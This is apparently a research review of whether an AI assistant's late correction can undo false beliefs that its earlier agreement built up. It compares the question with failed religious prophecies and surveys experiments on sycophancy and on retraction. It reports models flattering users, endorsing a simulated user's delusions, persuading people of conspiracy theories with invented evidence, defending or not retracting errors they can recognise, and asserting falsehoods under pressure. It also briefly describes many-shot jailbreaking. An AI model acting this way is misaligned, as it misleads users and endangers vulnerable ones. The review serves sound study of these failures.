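Balch and colleagues compared the three groups to find out why Jensen's followers were so demoralised while the other two claimed victory.

| | Martin's group | Pentecostal group | Jensen's sect |
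|---|---|---|---|
| Where believers were | Mostly in one house | In shelters linked by intercom | Scattered over four states |
| The leader's explanation | Came within hours | Could reach everyone quickly | Changed over months and spread by word of mouth |
| Who faced the press | The group | The group | Only the leader |

They concluded that the social situation mattered more than individual psychology. People in an ambiguous situation look to others for an explanation, and people who defend a belief to reporters recommit to it.

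However, Balch and colleagues relied on the 1956 book for their account of Martin's group. If Kelly is right, Martin's followers believed the prophecy for only days or weeks after it failed, even though they had company, a quick explanation and a chance to speak to the press. These advantages may therefore delay the collapse of a belief but not prevent it.

Having beliefs beyond the prediction seems to have helped more. Jensen's followers could fall back on more than a century of Baha'i teachings, and over the summer they talked less about bombs and more about living by those principles. According to Balch and colleagues, Martin's followers had no such option as a group because her prediction was the only basis for membership. Kelly (2025) argues in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* that groups that base a prophecy on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, do better after it fails than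 groups that rely on a leader's personal revelations.

A theory that a user and a chatbot invented together has no tradition to support it. In that respect it is more like Martin's prophecy than Jensen's, which is some reason to expect it to be fragile. A user whose false belief comes from an established religion or political movement could still find support elsewhere after the assistant withdrew its own.

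### The Millerites and the missing groups

William Miller, an American student of the Bible, is the clearest example of a prophet who retracted his prediction. His estimated 50,000 followers expected Christ to return in 1843 and then, after two revisions, in 1844. After the last date passed, he told them, "I confess my error and acknowledge my disappointment."

In Melton's account, most of the Millerites were not ready to follow him. One believer, Hiram Edson, decided that the date was right but that they had expected the wrong event. He believed that on October 22, 1844, Christ had entered the innermost room of the heavenly temple instead of coming to earth. Those who agreed became the Seventh-day Adventists, and Melton counted several million people as modern heirs of the Millerites.

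*Challenging Authority* (Dunfield, 2011) describes the same events very differently. In its account, the movement quickly dissolved as Miller admitted his error, and most of his followers returned to their old churches and confessed their mistakes. Only a few kept studying the Bible to explain what had happened in 1844. The current size of the church that grew out of the movement doesn't show which account is right, because a small remnant could have grown into millions over the next century and a half. So Miller's confession may have persuaded most of his followers or very few of them.

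The same problem distorts the wider record. Suppose twenty groups see a prophecy fail and eighteen break up within weeks. A sociologist who looks for such groups ten years later will mostly find the two that survived, and may conclude that failed prophecies do groups little harm. Kelly argues that this has happened in the study of new religions. Of the five groups Melton presented as survivors, Kelly counts two that disintegrated immediately, one that lost many members, and one whose fate nobody can verify. Another influential survey, by Lorne Dawson in 1999, included a Canadian group that no longer existed.

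Kelly concludes that the most common outcome of a failed prophecy is the end of the group. This conclusion is more convincing than the older view that such failures strengthen groups, but it is based on case studies that were not randomly sampled. It is also about groups, and a group can end while some former members go on believing.

### Dissonance in the laboratory

Besides studying failed prophecies, psychologists have often tested the theory of cognitive dissonance through induced compliance, in which they get people to argue against their own opinion and then see whether the opinion changes. The theory predicts more change among people who felt free to refuse, because those who only followed instructions have an excuse for what they argued. In a 1983 experiment, students wrote essays in favour of banning alcohol on campus, and those who wrote voluntarily moved further towards supporting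 the ban.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a much larger test by 39 laboratories in 19 countries, with nearly 4,900 participants. The essay topic at most of the labs was a proposed increase in tuition fees. Researchers told some students to write in support of it and let others choose whether to, while a control group wrote on a neutral subject. Students who argued for the increase changed their attitudes more than the control group did, but those who had a choice changed no more than those who did not.

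The labs therefore confirmed that arguing for a position can change someone's attitude, but they did not find the pattern that was supposed to show that dissonance causes the change. The students may simply have thought of reasons that persuaded them, as those who wrote about firefighters seem to have done. Willem Sleegers, who led the project with David Vaidis, still thinks the effect of writing tends to support the core of the theory. The result counts against one prediction, tested with one method, and leaves open whether dissonance explains other behaviour.

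None of these students learned that a cherished belief was false, so the experiment can't show how people respond to disproof. It is more relevant to the weeks before a late correction. A user who argues for a theory at length may become more convinced of it, whether they volunteered the arguments or the assistant asked for them.

### A failed date and a changed answer

Events disprove a failed prediction, while in a late correction the assistant contradicts what it said earlier. The correction is weaker in one way, because a user can dismiss it as the work of a new filter, but Martin's followers could see that there was no flood. If the user does so, Festinger's fourth condition, undeniable disproof, would not hold.

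In another way the correction is stronger, because an assistant that clearly takes back its agreement doesn't offer the user a way to keep the belief. Martin and Jensen both explained their failures away, and followers who wanted to keep believing could adopt the explanation. An assistant trying to be kind could easily offer a similar explanation by accident. If it called a false theory "ahead of its time" or "true as a metaphor," it would give the user a way to keep the belief, roughly as Edson did for the Millerites.

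Miller and Martin are the closest parallels, because in both cases the person who made the prediction later backed down. By Kelly's account, Martin recanted and the group's belief collapsed. But her followers had begun to scatter in the last days of December 1954, and the magazine did not print her remarks until 1955, so her recantation may have been a result of the collapse rather than its cause. Miller's confession was much plainer, but historians disagree about its effect.

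Even if Festinger was right about groups, his fifth condition suggests that a correction is unlikely to entrench the belief of a user who developed a theory alone with an assistant. The assistant is that user's only supporter, and the correction takes the support away. Balch and colleagues note that the members of Martin's group most likely to give up were those who were alone when the prophecy failed. Entrenchment would be more likely if the user then found other believers, perhaps in one of the online communities that have protested when companies changed their models.

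## Experiments in which an AI raises a belief and an AI corrects it

Researchers who study chatbots usually ask people to rate a belief from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, so they can measure how far an assistant raised the belief and how far a correction lowered it. Most of their experiments stop after the assistant has raised the belief, but Costello and colleagues also tested a correction.

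### What agreement does to people

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. Everyone saw 2-4-6, told a chatbot their guess at the rule, and rated how likely it was to be right. A typical guess is that the numbers go up by two. The chatbot then offered two more sets, one at a time, and participants gave a new guess and rating after each.

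The groups differed in how the chatbot chose its sets. The table's last column shows the change in confidence from the first round to the final round, in points out of 100.

| Sets the chatbot offered | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sets that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever ordinary GPT-5.1 chose | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Sets that broke the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

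Ordinary GPT-5.1 had about the same effect as a chatbot instructed to confirm people's guesses. Neither needed to give false information, since a set like 8-10-12 fits the rule. The fall of 57 points in the last row suggests that people can drop an idea very quickly when the evidence stops fitting it. But these participants had held the idea for only a few minutes, and 16% of the group in that row gave no final rating, compared with 2% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

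*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans either discussed gun control with one of three versions of GPT-4o or talked to GPT-4o about cats and dogs. One version affirmed their views, one questioned them, and one had no special instructions. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and healthcare. Affirming chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while questioning chatbots made them less so.

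The third experiment separated the effects of one-sided facts and praise. The facts were the main influence on people's attitudes, while praise mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This is another reason for an assistant to correct its one-sided account of the facts as well as take back its praise. Participants also considered the affirming chatbots unbiased and the questioning ones highly biased, so a user might think that an assistant had become biased when it finally disagreed.

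In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a model for eight rounds. The model approved of what half of them had done and disapproved of what the other half had done. On seven-point scales, those who received approval felt 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The differences were larger in two experiments with 1,605 people who imagined themselves in a written scenario.

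Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, because people often took neutral replies as approval. The gap therefore combines the effects of approval and disapproval, and some of it may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves.

### Flattery that did not push people further

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that talking to a sycophantic chatbot made people's choices more moderate. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, chatted with an AI or didn't, and then decided.

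The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it and being more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. Yet after chatting with it, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chat. A version instructed to be more sycophantic weakened this effect but did not push people further apart than no chat did. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers beforehand, and 82% expected the ordinary chatbot to push people apart.

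The likely reason is that the chatbot also told people things they had not considered. On questions with a correct answer, it made them slightly more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the chatbot without special instructions also had no effect on attitudes in the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues. So an assistant does not always cause the rise in belief that a late correction has to reverse. The rise seems to depend on how one-sided the assistant's information is.

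A user with a private theory may benefit less from the assistant's information than these participants did. A model can draw on the usual arguments economists know for and against an investment decision, but nobody had written arguments against chronoarithmics before ChatGPT named it.

### The closest test of a late correction

Costello and colleagues asked American adults to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 out of 100 could continue. In Study 1, which had 1,092 participants, the researchers removed the safeguards from GPT-4o, instructed it to argue for or against the theory, and allowed it to invent evidence. Participants sent four or five messages on average, and the median conversation lasted about five minutes.

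Belief rose by 13.6 points among people whose model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points among the rest. The difference in size between the rise and the fall could have been due to chance.

The researchers then corrected the people they had misled, in two stages. Participants first read a notice that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and had to confirm that they understood this. They then talked to a new instance of GPT-4o, which was given the whole earlier conversation, including the persuading model's instructions, and told to find and rebut each false claim.

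Study 2 repeated the experiment with 814 people and the standard version of GPT-4o, which promoted conspiracy theories almost as effectively.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise after the persuasion | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| Fall after the correction | 19.2 | 15.4 |
| Final belief compared with the start | 5.8 lower | 3.2 lower |
| Share of the lift removed | about 140% | about 130% |

The rows do not add up exactly because the researchers adjusted the first figure for differences in starting belief. In both studies, the correction brought the average belief below its level before the experiment.

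Study 4 used newer models as persuaders. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 16, 21 and 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. GPT-4o again delivered the corrections, which again reversed the effect of the persuasion, so the corrector evidently did not have to be as capable as the persuader.

The researchers measured belief only after both stages of the correction. The notice withdrew the support for the theory and the second conversation contradicted it, so their separate effects are unknown. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that a single AI debunking conversation lowered belief by about 17 and 13 points in two earlier experiments, though those participants already believed their conspiracy theories and no AI had just misled them. Since the second conversation alone might account for most of the fall,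 the results are weak evidence that admitting the deception helped.

### What the persuasion left behind

A late correction can bring belief below its starting point and still reduce it less than an earlier correction would have. In Study 1, people who heard only arguments against their theory ended 12.1 points below where they started, while those who heard arguments for it and then a correction ended 5.8 points below. In Study 2, the figures were 12.9 and 3.2.

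People whom an AI first misled and then corrected ended with belief roughly 6 to 10 points higher than people whom an AI had only argued with. Part of that gap may have arisen because the debunking model could attack the whole theory and invent evidence against it, while the correcting model only had to rebut false claims. The gap is still what we would expect if some of the original persuasion survived, and it is a reason to correct a user early even if a late correction would work.

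Some of the persuasion may have survived because many of the persuading model's claims were true. In Study 1, about 27% of its checkable claims for the theory were clearly false. In Study 3, Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate arguments, and belief rose less, by 4.6 points on average, partly because the model sometimes argued against the theory instead. When it followed its instructions, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, much like the factual chatbot in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues.

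A user could therefore notice that the list of retracted errors did not include the most persuasive facts, and reasonably conclude that the case for the theory was still good.

### Whom people trusted

People's trust in AI rose more after a conversation with the model that misled them than after one with the debunking model (0.52 versus 0.37 points on a seven-point scale in Study 1). They also rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger, found it more collaborative, and thought it gave them more new information. They considered the two models about equally unbiased.

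The advantage in trust is small, and the evidence for it is mixed. It was only marginally significant in Study 2. Trust was slightly higher after debunking in a pooled analysis of all four studies, restricted to conversations in which the model followed its instructions. The trust question was about AI technologies like ChatGPT in general, not the model the participant had just talked to. Participants answered it before the correction, so their answers don't measure whether they lost trust when they learned of the deception.

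Participants who trusted AI more at the outset shifted their beliefs further in whichever direction the model argued, while frequent users of AI shifted theirs less. A user like Brooks might both trust AI and use it heavily, and these results don't show which would matter more.

### How this differs from weeks of agreement

Several features of the experiment probably made the correction look more effective than it would be after weeks of agreement.

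| In the experiment | In a real late correction | Probable effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation of about five minutes | Hundreds of messages over days or weeks | Overstates success, because participants had fewer reasons to give up |
| People were unsure at the start and had not invented the theory | The theory is often the user's own | Overstates success, though perhaps only slightly |
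| The correction came within minutes | It comes after the user has built on the belief | Overstates success |
| Researchers disclosed the deception | The assistant has only its own word | Overstates success |
| A separate instance made the correction | The same assistant may have to reverse itself | Unclear |
| Nobody measured belief again later | The user lives with the correction for months | Overstates lasting success |

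Being unsure at the start may matter less than it seems, because a delusional spiral can begin with idle curiosity, as when Brooks merely wondered whether numbers might change. The larger difference is in what people believed just before the correction. The average participant in Study 1 had reached a belief rating of about 69 out of 100, and had not told anyone about the theory or contacted a security agency.

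Using a separate instance for the correction could have strengthened or weakened its effect. That instance had no earlier praise to contradict and was explicitly told to look for errors. An assistant in the middle of a long chat has neither advantage, so its correction may be weaker. But a user might take an assistant's admission of its own error more seriously than a correction from a separate instance. Sen and Lee, however, found such admissions no more effective at changing beliefs.

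Costello and colleagues also had no group that they misled but did not correct. Little of a 14-point rise would fade within a few minutes, so the lack of this group barely affects the immediate result. It would matter much more in an experiment that lasted weeks.

### How long AI corrections last

In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested corrections of theories that were only days old. After the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, 472 people who suspected a conspiracy talked to a model that argued against their theory, read a list of known facts, or chatted about something else. They repeated the experiment with 1,042 people after the assassination of Charlie Kirk, a political activist, in September 2025.

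Compared with the unrelated chat, the corrective conversation lowered belief by 7.0 points after the attempt on Trump's life and by 7.5 points after the Kirk assassination. Both times, it lowered belief by about 6 points more than the list of facts did. These effects are less than half the fall in Study 1 of the misleading-AI experiments. The public knew almost nothing about the man who shot at Trump, so the model relied less on facts and reasoning than it does against older conspiracy theories, and urged caution more often. More information was available after the Kirk assassination, and the model used much the same kinds of argument as it does against older theories.

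Evidence about a user's private theory may be as scarce as it was after the attack on Trump. If a user believes that strangers are sending him coded messages, for example, the model can't point to a faulty line in a proof.

The follow-ups came one to two months later, but they asked about different events. Two months after the first attack, police found a gunman on Trump's property. The odds of saying that the truth about this new incident would stay hidden were about half as high among people who had received the corrective conversation. After the Kirk experiment, 872 participants returned and answered questions about a shooting at a Michigan church. The earlier conversation made no significant difference to conspiracy beliefs about that shooting, although participants who had received it scored 3.3 points lower on general belief in conspiracies.

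These results suggest that an AI correction can change how people approach later events, but they do not show how long the corrected belief stayed weaker. Costello, Rabb and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI conversations durably reduced belief in well-known conspiracy theories. That finding is more directly relevant, but the participants had not acquired those beliefs from the AI that corrected them. A user whose belief an AI reinforced can reopen the old chat and reread weeks of praise, a personal record that someone who gives up a theory about the moon landing does not have.

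### Whether people listen to an assistant that has been wrong

A user who is corrected late learns that the assistant has been wrong for a long time, which is a reason to doubt the correction too. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a poor record reduces an assistant's influence. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. In the first four discussions, the AI argued always for the right answer, always for the wrong one, or for each half the time. The fifth discussion showed how persuasive it still was.

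When participants saw the correct answer after every discussion, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. When they never saw the correct answers, the assistant that had been right persuaded them 38% of the time and the one that had been wrong 48%, and the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive. People evidently could not tell from the conversations alone that the assistant had misled them four times in a row.

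This helps explain how a user can still trust an assistant after weeks of bad advice, since a user with a private theory rarely sees the correct answer. It also gives an assistant some reason to correct its errors even if it expects to lose credibility, because people who never learn of the errors continue to be persuaded by it.

It is less clear how the result applies to the correction itself. If the user treats the correction like the feedback in this experiment, the assistant loses influence just when it needs to be believed. But the experimenters supplied that feedback, and participants had no reason to doubt it. A user who doubts the assistant may also doubt its statement that it was wrong, and keep trusting what it said earlier.

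People can trust an AI less and still be influenced by it. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it affected their judgement just as much as one they attributed to a person. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants had less trust in a chatbot that opposed their views than in the other chatbots, yet it shifted their opinions more. An assistant that corrects a user's belief could therefore lose some of the user's trust and still weaken that belief.

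Feeling close to a chatbot might also make its corrections more effective. Sen and Lee found that participants who felt more connected to their chatbot, Drew, changed their belief more after the correction, but only when Drew made it. One of them said, "I didn't lose any trust in Drew." If the same holds after weeks of conversation, an attached user might accept a correction from the assistant that he would reject from his brother. However, the researchers did not experimentally vary how close participants felt to Drew. Those who felt closer may have believed its error more firmly to begin with, leaving more belief for the correction to remove.

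### Signs of entrenchment

None of these AI corrections strengthened the average belief. The closest thing to evidence of entrenchment comes from *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), in which 336 people talked to chatbots that argued from a political standpoint. After reading the conversations, the researchers found that people with more extreme views might have become more entrenched when a chatbot disagreed with them. They call this finding exploratory, and people can argue back without becoming more certain.

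The results on unfolding conspiracy theories suggest the opposite. After the Kirk assassination, participants who started with a belief 20 points stronger in their theory lowered it by about 3 points more. After the attack on Trump, initial belief made no significant difference to how much people changed.

Some apparent entrenchment may be misreading. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, had 304 people rate a claim, read one AI reply and rate the claim again. A surprising number moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misunderstood which side it was on. These shifts were more common when the AI sounded unsure. A user who has heard weeks of agreement could easily mistake a hedged correction for more agreement. Their confidence might then rise even though they never resisted the correction. Researchers should ask participants what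 they think the assistant said before counting a rise as entrenchment.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have had the same assistant agree repeatedly with a person's own belief and then reverse itself. Sen and Lee tested a reversal without repeated agreement, while Costello and colleagues tested sustained persuasion followed by correction from a different source.

Researchers could run the missing experiment without building up a delusion about a participant's real life. They could give people records from an invented island and ask them to work out why its crops fail. Each participant would form a theory and discuss it with an assistant on ten days over two weeks. The researchers would know the true cause because they had generated the records. They would assign participants at random to one of six groups:

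1. The assistant agrees throughout and never corrects the theory.
2. It agrees, then says that the theory is false.
3. It agrees, then says that its agreement was never evidence for the theory.
4. It agrees, then says both.
5. It agrees, and a separate assistant then delivers the same message as in group 4, reworded to refer to the first assistant.
6. It disputes the theory from the first day.

Participants would rate their belief at the start, just before the correction, just after it, and a month later. The first group's ratings would show how confident people would have been without a correction. Comparing groups 4 and 5 would show whether it matters who makes the correction, and comparing groups 4 and 6 would show how much waiting weakens it.

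Ratings alone would not be enough, because people often keep using a claim after they have stopped endorsing it. The researchers could also let participants bet small sums on next year's harvest and ask them to advise an imaginary farmer. They should measure trust in this assistant before and after it reverses itself. Another group could hear the assistant agree once and then spend two weeks discussing other subjects with it, which would separate the effects of repetition and delay.

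The experiment would need many participants, but not an impossible number. In the number task, changes in confidence had standard deviations of roughly 20 to 36 points. If the standard deviation here were 25, the experiment would need about 390 people per group, or about 2,350 across the six main groups, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 5 points. Costello and colleagues analysed data from 3,996 people across their four studies, although their participants only had to stay for one session.

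Detecting a minority whom the correction entrenches would take more people. Suppose 15% of uncorrected people become noticeably more confident by chance, and a correction raises that share to 20%. The researchers would need about 900 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. With 390, they would probably miss it, and could report that the correction worked on average even though it made one person in twenty more confident in a false theory.

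## Tests of whether assistants take back earlier agreement

In the proposed island experiment, the assistant reverses itself because the researchers tell it to. Outside the laboratory nobody gives that instruction, and an assistant that has agreed with a user for weeks may keep agreeing. Researchers can measure how often models reverse themselves by giving them conversations in which the assistant has already wrongly agreed with the user.

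### Why a model tends to repeat itself

A language model writes by predicting, one token at a time, how the conversation will continue. If the assistant has called a theory brilliant forty times, more praise is a likely continuation.

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, attribute this to in-context learning, in which a model adapts to patterns in a conversation without further training. They compare long delusional chats with jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety training. In one kind of jailbreak, an attacker fills the context with examples of an assistant misbehaving, and the more examples there are, the more likely the model is to misbehave too. Weeks of agreeing with a user in a delusional spiral could have a similar effect, even though the user isn't attacking the model.

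Consistency is often good, because a model that drops a correct answer whenever the user objects is also being sycophantic. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports sycophancy in 18% of guidance chats with pushback from the user and 9% of those without it. A good assistant has to reverse itself when its earlier replies were wrong and hold firm when they were right, so it has to be able to tell which they were.

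### Errors that a model can recognise but doesn't retract

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested whether small open models would take back a single wrong answer without prompting. For example, they might ask a model to name a politician born in New York City. If it answered Hillary Clinton, who was born in Chicago, they asked it separately where she was born. They kept the wrong answers that the model contradicted when asked separately. Then they gave the model the original question again, with the wrong answer as the start of its reply, and let it continue.

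Llama 3.1 8B took back 26% of these wrong answers, Olmo 2 7B 13% and Qwen 2.5 7B 11%. On a second set of questions, which named a little-known parent and asked for their famous child, they took back 15%, 1.5% and 3%, respectively. When a model retracted an answer, that answer was wrong between 77% and 99% of the time, so the models missed errors far more often than they retracted correct answers.

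A model might fail to retract a wrong answer even though it represents the answer internally as false, or because it represents the answer as true while writing. To find out which, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to tell true answers from false ones on unrelated questions. The probe was poor at identifying which of the model's answers were correct but good at predicting which ones the model would retract. Pushing the internal activity towards "false" made the models retract more than 70% of all their answers, right and wrong, while pushing it towards "true" almost stopped retractions.

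These results favour the second explanation. A model can give the right fact when asked separately and still treat its own wrong answer as true in the original conversation. A user who doubts an answer therefore has reason to ask again in a new chat.

The percentages themselves are weak evidence about current assistants, because Yang and Jia used one-line facts and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for their main tests. They also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer and often retract errors in the process.

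### Anthropic's prefill tests

In December 2025, Anthropic ran prefill tests in which three models continued whole conversations from a broad set of older chats where Claude may have been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 10% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%.

Anthropic had not filtered the chats for bad replies, so some probably needed no correction, and Opus 4.5 did not necessarily fail in all of the other 90%. If only half the chats contained flattery worth taking back, a model with perfect judgement would score 50%. Anthropic still thought the results left significant room for improvement.

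The same models did much better on chats about mental health struggles, suicide and self-harm. Opus 4.5 gave a suitable reply in 91% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 73%, and the older Opus 4.1 in 36%. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different chats and standards, but it suggests that the earlier conversation only partly explains why models fail to change direction. A cheerful user with a wrong theory may give the model a less obvious reason to do so than a user who mentions suicide.

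Opus 4.5 also rarely started flattering people. It scored at least 70% lower for sycophancy than Opus 4.1 when another model played the user over dozens of exchanges. So a low sycophancy score in new conversations doesn't mean that a model will take back flattery already in the chat.

In its April 2026 tests, Anthropic had Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview continue guidance chats in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. Using such chats removes the main doubt about the 2025 figures. Both models were significantly less sycophantic than their predecessors, and Opus 4.7's rate of sycophancy on relationship questions was half that of Opus 4.6. Anthropic had trained the new models on invented relationship scenarios in which users criticise the assistant's first answer or give it a lot of one-sided detail. But it also changed many other things between models, and says it can't tell how much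 this training contributed.

An assistant can also stop flattering a user without retracting anything. In one chat, a user wanted praise for their writing and eventually asked for an estimate of their intelligence based on it. Sonnet 4.6 gave an excessively flattering answer. Mythos Preview declined, saying it had too little information. Declining was better, but it did not retract any earlier praise of the writing. A test that counts sycophantic replies would record a success, even though the user had received no late correction.

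Later Claude models have not improved on every related measure. Anthropic found some regressions in how Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded to users discussing suicide and self-harm, and largely addressed them by changing the standing instructions the models receive on claude.ai. It rated Opus 5 about level with Opus 4.8 on user wellbeing. It also found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to assert falsehoods that the model judged fairly harmless. These results do not measure retraction directly, but they are a reason not to assume that each new model will correct itself better than the last.

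### One delusional history, five models

Nicholls and colleagues gave five models the same delusional conversation and had people rate what the models wrote next. A researcher had created the conversation in September 2025 by chatting with GPT-5 Instant as Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man. Over 116 turns, or about 30,000 tokens, Lee became convinced that reality was a computer simulation and that he could edit it. The chatbot took the name Anima, claimed it was becoming conscious, and helped him keep a log of the evidence.

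Each model received none of this history, the first 50 turns, or all 116, followed by one of 16 test messages from Lee. In these messages he proposes, for example, to stop his psychiatric medication, hide his beliefs from his psychiatrist, or recruit followers. Four of the messages made sense only after the full history. Raters who didn't know which model had written a reply scored it from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion as true, and four safe ones, such as challenging it or suggesting outside help.

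| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | Risky with or without it |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08 |
| GPT-4o (2024 version) | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 2.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.47 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 by turn 50, then levelled off |

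The same conversation made Gemini and GPT-4o riskier but made the two safest models more likely to intervene. According to the researchers, Gemini and GPT-4o treated the earlier dialogue as a worldview to inherit, while the two safest models treated it as evidence to evaluate. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-5 had written Anima's half of the conversation, which GPT-5.2 rejected three months later.

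Gemini often objected to Lee's plans while accepting the beliefs behind them. After 50 turns, it urged him to stay on his medication so that he could keep cataloguing glitches in the simulation. That argument could stop persuading him as soon as he decided that Gemini had misunderstood the simulation's rules.

One test message revealed the experiment and asked the model to assess the conversation so far. Gemini then acknowledged that it had missed a mental health crisis and reinforced Lee's delusions. Like the small models that Yang and Jia tested, it could identify the error when asked directly but mostly didn't act on it in the conversation. GPT-4o defended its earlier responses even when asked to assess them.

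### How the two safer models took it back

GPT-5.2 cited Lee's own earlier statements as reasons for concern. In one reply it apologised and wrote, "Earlier, I should have redirected much more firmly instead of continuing metaphors". When Lee asked for a letter telling his family about the simulation, it refused and instead drafted one asking them for help.

The word "metaphors" is a weakness in that apology, because Anima had claimed to be conscious and had helped Lee document the simulation as fact. Nicholls and colleagues warn that a user could experience this rewording as a withdrawal from something shared, or even as gaslighting. It could also let Lee keep the belief in another form, as the believers did when they decided that their prophecy had come true invisibly. Nicholls and colleagues also found GPT-5.2's style rather distant, with long replies full of bullet points.

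Claude Opus 4.5 usually broke out of the shared story altogether, in roughly four steps:

1. It stopped the exchange, often with some version of "Lee, I need to pause here", and described his experiences as symptoms.
2. It disowned the name Anima and said that it was not a conscious being.
3. It admitted fault. One reply said, "I got caught up in the beauty of the framework we were building".
4. It directed him to other people while telling him that it wasn't abandoning him.

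The first two steps contradict the belief, and the third begins to withdraw the earlier support for it. The withdrawal is incomplete because someone can get caught up in a beautiful framework that is still partly right.

Claude also had lapses. After the full history, it answered Lee's question about recruiting followers with "I'm not saying the awakening isn't real. The ledger is real", before warning that he could cause harm. In another reply, it took on the Anima persona again while urging him to seek outside help. In a live chat, one reply like this could undo much of an earlier retraction.

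The researchers conclude that when a correction comes late, acknowledging the assistant's part in the delusion "may be the most credible bridge available". This gives the user a reason for the change. A sudden, unexplained reversal could feel like abandonment and leave the user still holding the belief but without the companion that helped build it.

This judgement is plausible from reading the replies, but the study didn't test it. No real user saw any of them, and the conversation stopped after each one, so nobody knows whether someone like Lee would have accepted Claude's apology, argued with it or moved to another chatbot. The researchers also used only one history and generated a single reply for nearly every combination of model, message and history. When they regenerated two of the replies five times each, the model's stance mostly stayed the same.

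### Apologies for replies the model did not write

GPT-5.2 and Claude apologised for replies that GPT-5 Instant had written, because they could not tell from the text that another model had written them. Claude's statement that it got caught up in the framework fits the conversation, but it can't be an accurate report of why those replies agreed with Lee.

The same thing can happen whenever a newer model continues an old chat. Even a model that wrote the earlier replies may rely only on the text when it explains them. This weakens a withdrawal such as "I would have agreed with anything", because the user can reasonably ask how the assistant knows. A claim about what the chat contains, such as that none of the assistant's earlier replies tested the theory, is safer because the user can scroll up and check.

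### Real transcripts

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used chats from 18 real people who had reported psychological harm from them, instead of the fictional Lee. The researchers selected stretches of up to 20 messages in which the original chatbot, usually GPT-4o, had shown one of the 16 behaviours under study. The model under test replied to each user message, and GPT-5.1 scored the reply. The researchers then restored the original chatbot's reply before moving to the next message, so any correction the tested model had made was missing from the conversation when it replied again.

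The table shows how often models displayed two of these behaviours.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Attributed grand significance, for example to the user's ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 85.4% | 81.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 36.7% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 6.7% |

GPT-4o's result is a reason to read the others cautiously. It did far better than the original chatbot, although most of the original replies had come from some version of GPT-4o. The researchers had picked those replies because they were bad, and a second attempt will usually be better, which is another case of regression to the mean. The original chats may also have included memories and standing instructions that the test leaves out. Selecting bad replies could make newer models look better in Anthropic's April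 test too.

Even so, the newer models differ greatly on the same transcripts, which selection can't easily explain. GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed a delusion, even after up to 20 messages of delusional conversation. The scoring does not record whether the model also took back what the earlier replies had said.

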